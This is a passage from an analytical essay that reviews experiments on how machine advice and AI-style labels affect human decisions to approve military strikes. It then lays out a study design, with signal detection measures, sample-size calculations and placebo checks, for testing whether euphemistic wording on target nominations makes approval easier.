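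Nobody in this experiment decided whether to kill, so it applies to strikes only by analogy. A Maven user who sees a button marked "accept" has one suggested action and the right to refuse it. But refusing a strike, unlike refusing to steer a failing drone, can be the right decision, and it leaves people alive. The user therefore has something closer to two options, if they can really refuse. Where commanders expect every nomination to be approved, refusing may become as meaningless a choice as it was for the drone's supervisors.

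### Labels on a video feed

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) mainly varied the words on the screen. Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres from colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and either aimed and clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out.

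In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes left a cabin and took out a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past and took out a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels. The rest had labels made to look like the output of image-recognition software, and half of these labels were wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the trainee shot someone with a weapon or spared someone without one.

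The labels had no statistically significant effect on the first 54 trainees. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred and darkened it and tested 27 more, again finding no significant effect. They conclude that such labels neither help nor hurt, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes.

The second round doesn't support much of a conclusion. In the blurred clips with the cabin, the coefficient for having no label was −0.55 (standard error 0.31, 95 percent confidence interval about −1.16 to 0.06). This coefficient compares unlabelled clips with the average of all three conditions, and a negative value means fewer correct decisions. The data are therefore compatible with both a two-thirds cut in the odds of deciding correctly and no effect.

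The estimate is large when converted into percentages. For a person in military clothing with a rifle, the study's predicted rate of correct decisions is 87 percent with an incorrect label and 70 percent with none (its published coefficients seem to imply 72). An effect of that size would matter a great deal in a war. It would also be strange, because it would mean that wrong labels helped. In the blurred footage, trainees decided correctly 72.2 percent of the time with wrong labels, 69.4 percent with correct ones and 66.7 percent with none. Chance explains that order better than any theory of trust, but 27 people are too few to rule those theories out.

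The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels. Half the labels were wrong, a far higher error rate than an army would accept from real software, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting the accuracy at 80 percent in future. Some trainees also found the clips slow, so they had time to look for themselves.

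Even so, some trainees thought the labels had affected them. For the clear footage, trainees most often answered that a label had made no difference. For the blurred footage, they reported a negative effect on the decision in 45.2 percent of answers about incorrect labels, and a positive effect in 37.7 percent of answers about correct labels. The trainees' choices don't confirm these reported effects.

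Scoring decisions only as correct or incorrect can also hide the effect of a euphemism. Suppose trainees saw 100 people with rifles and 100 with cameras, and a mild label made them shoot 10 more people in each group. They would make 10 more correct decisions and 10 more errors, so their total score would stay the same even though the label had made them readier to shoot everyone. If Bandura's theory is right, a mild word should have this kind of effect, so a study of wording has to count shots at armed and unarmed people separately.

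Judging by the published figures, the trainees seem to have been quick to shoot already. In the clear footage, when a person in military clothing was incorrectly labelled, the model predicts correct decisions 94 percent of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32 percent if the person held a camera, so trainees shot most of the people with cameras. The researchers attribute this to the camera's unusual shape, which is plausible.

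Yet the paper also describes the trainees as hesitant, because their decisions to withhold fire were correct 96.1 percent of the time and their decisions to shoot only 68.9 percent. Those percentages seem to be grouped by what the trainees did. If so, almost everyone they spared was unarmed, but so were nearly a third of the people they shot, which means they tended to shoot too much.

### Why the results conflict

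Some of the disagreement arises because the studies addressed different questions. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people follow a machine, while the Israeli experiment tested whether people follow a machine less often than they follow a human. Suppose officers who disagree with an adviser give way 60 percent of the time to a machine and 75 percent of the time to a human. Holbrook's design would correctly show a lot of deference to the machine, and the Israeli design would correctly show algorithm aversion.

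The difficulty of the task explains more. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen briefly, with nothing to check their memory against. Kahn's cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australian trainees could watch the person's hands. People seem to rely on a machine when they can't see the answer for themselves. In this respect, a commander with a short brief is more like Holbrook's participants than a drone crew with live video is.

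Participants in both American experiments answered before they saw any advice, but they changed their answers at very different rates. Including the rounds in which the robot agreed with them, Holbrook's laboratory participants changed about 30 percent of their identifications, and the West Point cadets changed about 6 percent. (A summary table in the West Point paper gives 14 percent, still less than half of Holbrook's figure, without explaining the discrepancy.) Committing to an answer first clearly isn't enough to stop people from changing it when they have little confidence in it. It could still help somewhat, since changing an answer means admitting a mistake, but neither team included a comparison group that saw the advice first.

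Seeing the machine's errors also matters. Holbrook's participants never learned that the robot's advice was random, whereas the Australian trainees could see wrong labels beside the objects they described. In war, the person who approves a strike often gets no such feedback, especially where staff record the unidentified dead as enemies.

The participants also differed, but not in a way that clearly explains the results. Military participants were averse to machine advice in Israel, responded much the same to human and machine advice at West Point, and showed some deference to bad advice in *Split-Second Decisions*. Most were cadets around 20 years old who had never approved a real strike. The Israeli sample is much larger, and its participants had probably all heard about AI targeting in Gaza, which could have made them warier of a machine or more used to one.

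No real lives were at stake in any of these experiments. The Israeli participants became more wary of the machine when more imaginary civilians were at risk, but Holbrook's participants followed random advice even after being told that children could die. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course for taking part. These simulations can't show whether real deaths would make people more careful or more eager to share the blame with a machine.

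### What each experiment varied

None of the published accounts of these experiments mentions comparing euphemistic wording with plain wording. The findings on overtrust, aversion and felt responsibility therefore describe the setting in which a euphemism would appear, but do not measure its effect.

Two experiments came fairly close to testing sanitized wording. Tossell and colleagues changed which value the advice stressed without adding new facts, and about half of the cadets changed their decisions. But "minimize total deaths" and "minimize civilian deaths" mean different actions, while "neutralize" and "kill" should mean the same one. Kahn and colleagues changed a phrase about how well the adviser had been tested, but that is a claim about reliability, more like a status label for the machine than sanitized wording.

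The labels in the Australian experiment varied in accuracy. The same experiment could test euphemism with little extra work by giving every clip a correct label and changing only the label's tone.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Accuracy | Explanation | Wording | Also varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Machine or human | Not mentioned | Less or more detail | Not mentioned | Expected collateral damage |
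| Kahn and colleagues | Machine, human or no advice | Right or wrong | No | Well tested or still in testing | Difficulty |
| Tossell and colleagues | Robot or human | No | No | Which deaths to minimize | Nothing else |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Always a robot | Random | No | No | The robot's body and manner |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Machine or no advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Aggressive or conservative advice |
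| *Split-Second Decisions* | Machine or no advice | Sometimes obviously wrong | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Time pressure |
| Faas and colleagues | Always a machine | No | No | No | Number of options |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Machine label or no label | Right or wrong | No | Only to make the label right or wrong | Clothing, gender, object held, clarity |

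## How to test whether a label lowers the cost of approval

A test of sanitized wording has to measure what reviewers expect to feel as well as what they decide, because the claim concerns both.

### The reviewers and their cases

The reviewers should be staff officers, analysts and military lawyers who have completed a targeting course. Each reviewer sees the same 20 simulated nominations and approves or refuses each one. The experimenters randomly assign each reviewer to one wording (literal or sanitized) and one stated source (software or a human analyst), which makes four groups.

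Each reviewer sees the same wording throughout, because anyone who saw "kill" on one card and "neutralize" on the next might guess the purpose. Both sources come with the same sentence about reliability, since a single line about testing changed the West Point cadets' answers. Reviewers learn that some nominations break the rules, but not how many.

Ten of the nominations should be valid and ten invalid. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the team behind the Australian video experiment counted a decision as correct if it followed the law of war and the rules of engagement. That standard is easy to apply to a man with a rifle or a camera, but harder to apply to a nomination. A panel of lawyers and targeting officers could read a full file on each case, without seeing either card, and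 the experimenters could keep only the cases on which the panel agreed.

The card must show whatever makes a nomination invalid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI systems as a search for cues, and notes that people miss cues when the interface is poor or time is short. But the card should not include a warning that points to the problem. An outdated record with no flag would test for errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alert appeared. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors.

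Some invalid cases should require judgement, such as a strike that would kill ten civilians to stop one lookout. If a case only breaks a ban on intelligence older than 24 hours, the reviewer just has to compare two times, and guilt can't affect the answer.

### A matched pair

Here is one valid case in literal wording:

> Targeting software nominated this man, the commander of rocket team 7. In the past 12 hours, two independent sources placed him on the ground floor of a farmhouse. The proposed action is to kill him with one 250-pound bomb at 0300. The bomb is expected to kill one adult civilian in the next room. The expected result is that the team fires no rockets for two weeks.

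And here it is in sanitized wording:

> Nominated by: targeting software. Target: man, commander of rocket team 7. Location: ground floor of a farmhouse, where two independent sources placed him in the past 12 hours. Action: neutralize the commander with one 250-pound bomb at 0300. Expected collateral damage: one adult, in the next room. Expected result: the team fires no rockets for two weeks.

For the groups with a human source, "targeting software" becomes "intelligence analyst" and nothing else changes.

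Reviewers in the sanitized groups should learn in training, at least a day before the test, that "neutralize" means kill and "collateral damage" means civilian deaths. This may weaken the euphemism, but without this training some reviewers could think they were approving a capture or property damage. In half of the 20 cases, only the target should be at risk, so that the cards differ only in the verb and the effect of "neutralize" can be estimated separately.

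Before the main test, a separate group of similar officers should read one version of each card, then answer from memory whether the commander will die if the strike succeeds, how many civilians will probably die, and how recent the intelligence is. If 96 percent of literal readers and 95 percent of sanitized readers know that a civilian will probably die, the pair of cards passes. If the figures are 96 and 80 percent, the experimenters need to rewrite it. A small check could miss a gap in recall. With 100 readers of each version and recall near 95 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the check needs several hundred readers.

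### Measuring each link

The claim has four links, and each needs its own measure:

| Link | Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer takes in the word | Choosing the phrase on the cards from a list, after the last case | A reviewer may recognize a word that had no effect |
| The reviewer pictures the strike differently | Describing in one sentence what will happen at the farmhouse | Some reviewers will copy the card |
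| The reviewer expects less guilt | Rating expected guilt from 0 to 10, for approving and for refusing | The question may itself prompt guilt |
| The reviewer approves more readily | Approving or refusing, then rating certainty from 1 to 6 | Approvals can rise for other reasons |

The guilt question asks about refusing as well as approving because a refusal can leave friendly troops under fire. It should come before the decision, since people may later adjust their feelings to match what they chose. But a mild word may no longer affect a reviewer who has just thought about guilt. The experimenters could ask half the reviewers before each decision and the other half only after the last case. If the wording changed approvals only among the reviewers asked at the end, asking about guilt earlier probably cancelled the wording's effect.

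After the last case, everyone rates their distress and answers separate questions about duty to superiors and accountability for the deaths.

### What approval rates hide

Suppose reviewers with literal cards approve 80 percent of the valid nominations and 20 percent of the invalid ones, while reviewers with sanitized cards approve 88 and 30 percent. Since half the cases are valid, the overall approval rate rises from 50 to 59 percent.

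That rise doesn't show whether the reviewers got worse at their job. A clearer card might also have raised the overall rate to 59 percent, by leading them to approve 98 percent of valid nominations and still only 20 percent of invalid ones. All the extra approvals would have been correct.

Reviewers with sanitized cards approve 50 percent more invalid strikes, yet the share of correct decisions falls only from 80 to 79 percent. Relying on that share would hide the change, as it could have in the Australian experiment.

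Signal detection theory separately measures how well reviewers tell valid nominations from invalid ones and how willing they are to approve. These totals mix the two. The theory assumes that each nomination gives the reviewer an impression of how acceptable the strike is. Valid nominations seem more acceptable on average, but some invalid ones seem more acceptable than some valid ones. The reviewer approves every nomination whose impression exceeds a private threshold.

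*Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of valid and invalid nominations. *Response bias*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A c of 0 means no bias, and a negative c means a bias towards approving. Both are in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the impressions spread.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. H is the share of valid nominations approved, F is the share of invalid ones approved, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (z of 50 percent is 0, and z of 80 percent is 0.84):

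- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For the literal cards, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c = 0. For the sanitized cards, z(88%) is 1.175 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d′ = 1.70 and c = −0.33.

| | Literal | Sanitized |
|---|---|---|
| Valid nominations approved | 80% | 88% |
| Invalid nominations approved | 20% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 79% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.33 |

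If a mild word makes approval easier, reviewers should still tell good nominations from bad ones as well as they did, but demand less before approving one.

The harm the shift does depends on what share of real nominations are valid. If 900 of 1,000 are valid, the sanitized wording adds 72 valid strikes and 10 invalid ones. If only 500 are valid, it adds 40 valid strikes and 50 invalid ones.

Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed their willingness to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar effect of AI advice. They asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, and gave some of them recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not reliably differ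 between the groups, but the decision threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower among people who saw recommendations. Changing one verb in the advice would probably have a smaller effect than adding the advice did, so the invented shift of 0.33 is large.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same method to measure how people respond to advice, with accepted correct advice in place of H and accepted incorrect advice in place of F. It counts only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Here, the nomination is itself advice to strike, so reviewers don't need to answer before seeing it. Asking them to would be a mistake, because they would judge the strike before reading the words being tested.

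The calculation assumes that impressions of valid and invalid nominations are equally spread out, which researchers can check with the certainty ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. It also fails when a reviewer approves all ten valid nominations or none of the invalid ones, because z is then infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov say that one remedy works reasonably well, which is to add 0.5 to the number approved and 1 to the number of cases, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent.

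### How many reviewers

A real effect may be much smaller than the invented one. Experimenters usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and a 5 percent significance level, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false positive if there is no effect. To compare approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is then:

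n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing 60 percent approval from 70 percent requires an n of about 353, while distinguishing 60 from 65 percent requires about 1,468, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

Twenty decisions by one reviewer are correlated, because some people are lenient and others strict. If this correlation is 0.2, the test needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many decisions as it would if they were independent. That requires 1,468 × 4.8 ÷ 20, or about 352 reviewers per wording and 704 in total, which is about three times the size of the West Point sample but well below the 2,015 Israeli personnel.

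Giving each reviewer more cases would not reduce the number of reviewers much. With 100 cases each instead of 20, the test would still need about 305 reviewers per wording, and they would be exhausted.

These figures apply to the overall approval rate. Valid and invalid nominations also need separate analyses, each with ten decisions per reviewer. About 80 reviewers per wording would be enough to detect the invented example's rise from 20 to 30 percent in approvals of invalid nominations.

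### Whether a machine source strengthens the effect

With 704 reviewers, the study can show whether sanitized wording raises approvals on average across the two nomination sources, but probably not whether the effect is larger when the nomination comes from a machine.

Answering that question means comparing two effects: that of wording on the software's nominations and that of wording on the analyst's. Each estimate uses only half the reviewers, so it is less certain than the estimate of the overall effect, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows that the standard error of this difference is twice that of the average effect. Halving that error to match requires four times as many reviewers, or about 2,800.

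Four times is enough only if the difference between the two effects is as large as their average:

| Rise in approvals with software | Rise with analyst | Difference | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | About 700 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | About 2,800 |
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | About 11,300 |

The last row is the case in the post's title. An experiment with 80 percent power to detect the average effect would have 10 percent power to detect a difference half as large, and statistically significant results would exaggerate that difference about threefold on average.

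Showing each reviewer ten nominations from each source would require fewer reviewers. If a reviewer's leniency didn't depend on the source, it would cancel out in the comparison, and about 470 reviewers would be enough to detect the five-point difference. But every reviewer would notice the source changing.

*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) advises medical researchers to state in advance whether their main question is such a difference or the average effect, because one trial usually can't test both well. For this test, the main question should be the average effect of wording. An army that cares only about machine nominations could drop the human source and give all 704 reviewers cards that name software as the source.

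A study could produce a false finding about machines by concluding that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not, a mistake the research-methods blog Data Colada warns against. For example, a six-point rise with software might pass the significance test while a five-point rise with an analyst narrowly fails it, though the two effects are nearly the same.

The percentage scale can mislead as well. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* explains that a small difference between effects may arise only because responses don't rise in a straight line with the mental process behind them. Lowering the threshold by 0.33 raises approvals from 50 to 63 percent, but from 90 to only 95 percent. If reviewers already approved 90 percent of the analyst's nominations and 50 percent of the software's, the same change in willingness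 would seem to have a larger effect on the software's nominations. Comparing the shifts in c would avoid this.

### How the test could go wrong

The wording might change what reviewers believe about facts that aren't on the card. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that people told a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where it is. In the same way, a reviewer who reads "neutralize" may assume that a lawyer has already cleared the strike. Researchers can check for this by asking reviewers about such beliefs directly, which Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. If reviewers who read the euphemism think legal review is more likely, the extra approvals may come from that belief and not from reduced moral discomfort.

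Adding "No lawyer has reviewed this nomination" to both versions would correct that belief, but Dafoe and colleagues found that stating details corrects beliefs only about those details and closely related ones. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't help. Describing the feature under study as a product of chance worked more broadly. Researchers could tell the reviewers that the headquarters has two card templates and picks one by case number, though this would also draw attention to the wording.

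Reviewers might guess the study's purpose and refuse more strikes to look principled. The experimenters should ask them at the end what they thought the study was about. If many reviewers who saw sanitized labels mention euphemism, a finding of no effect is only weak evidence that the labels don't influence approval.

Nobody dies in a simulation, so reviewers may expect to feel no guilt under either wording. Two extra cases, identical except that one has a child in the next room, would test for this. If reviewers don't expect to feel more guilt in the case with the child, either the measure isn't working or they aren't taking the task seriously, and the test can't show whether wording affects guilt.

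If people become habituated to a label, its effect should shrink between the first case and the last, whereas Bandura's theory of gradual disengagement predicts that it will grow. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the thresholds of people who received recommendations, with or without explanations, fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, so a short test can detect a trend. But 20 cases in an afternoon can't reproduce the effect of reading "neutralize" for years. It would help to recruit both newly trained and experienced officers, and to retest the same people after several months.

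### Using real approval logs

An army that changes its wording could also compare its approval records from before and after the change. If a headquarters replaced "neutralize" with "kill" on every card on 1 March, its logs would cover thousands of decisions involving real deaths, made by experienced officers who were not changing their behavior for a researcher.

However, new wording usually arrives with other changes, such as new training, software or rules, and the enemy may change tactics in the same month. The wording could also change which nominations staff send. Before the change, they might send 70 strong nominations and 30 weak ones, and the commander might approve 63 of the strong and 12 of the weak. Afterwards, staff who dislike writing "kill" on thin evidence might send the same number of strong nominations but only 10 weak ones, and the commander might approve 60 strong and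 3 weak. The approval rate would rise from 75 percent to 79 percent (63 of 80), even though the commander had become stricter with both kinds.

Logs also don't record which decisions were correct. Nobody learns whether a refused strike would have been valid, and if staff record the unidentified dead as enemies, the approved strikes look better than they were. Independent reviewers would have to judge a sample of the old files, with both labels removed, before anyone could calculate sensitivity or bias. Logs don't record expected guilt either, so researchers can't use them to explain why approvals changed.

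Placebo tests can expose some of the confounding. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe describe them in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* as checks for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold. Approvals of reconnaissance flights, whose forms kept their old wording, shouldn't change on 1 March, and strike approvals shouldn't jump on an arbitrary earlier date. If either happens, something other than the wording is probably affecting approvals.

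A better study would have several headquarters switch to literal wording on different dates, chosen at random, and compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. The decisions would still have real stakes, and the design would remove much of the confounding. But an army has few headquarters, and decisions made in the same one are not independent, so thousands of decisions from six headquarters would provide less evidence than the same number of independent decisions.

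### Which results would count for or against the claim

The experimenters should publish their interpretation before collecting any data. If the recall and placebo checks show no difference in what readers believe, these are reasonable readings:

| Result with sanitized wording | Meaning for the claim |
|---|---|
| Expected guilt falls, and c falls with sensitivity unchanged | Supports it |
| Expected guilt falls, but approvals don't change | Supports a lower psychological cost, weakens the claim about easier approval |
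| Approvals rise, but expected guilt doesn't fall | Weakens it, because wording matters for some other reason |
| Sensitivity falls, but expected guilt and c don't change | Gives it no support, because the cards have only become harder to judge |
| Neither guilt nor approvals change, and the margins of error exclude any effect worth caring about | Refutes it for these words and reviewers |
| Neither changes, but the margins are wide | Leaves it open |

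The experimenters must also say in advance how large an effect would matter. A rise of five percentage points in the approval rate is a reasonable threshold, since it would mean 50 more strikes for every 1,000 nominations. With 704 reviewers, the 95 percent margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.5 points. An estimated rise of 1 point would rule out a five-point effect, while an estimated rise of 3 points would be compatible with both a five-point effect and no effect.
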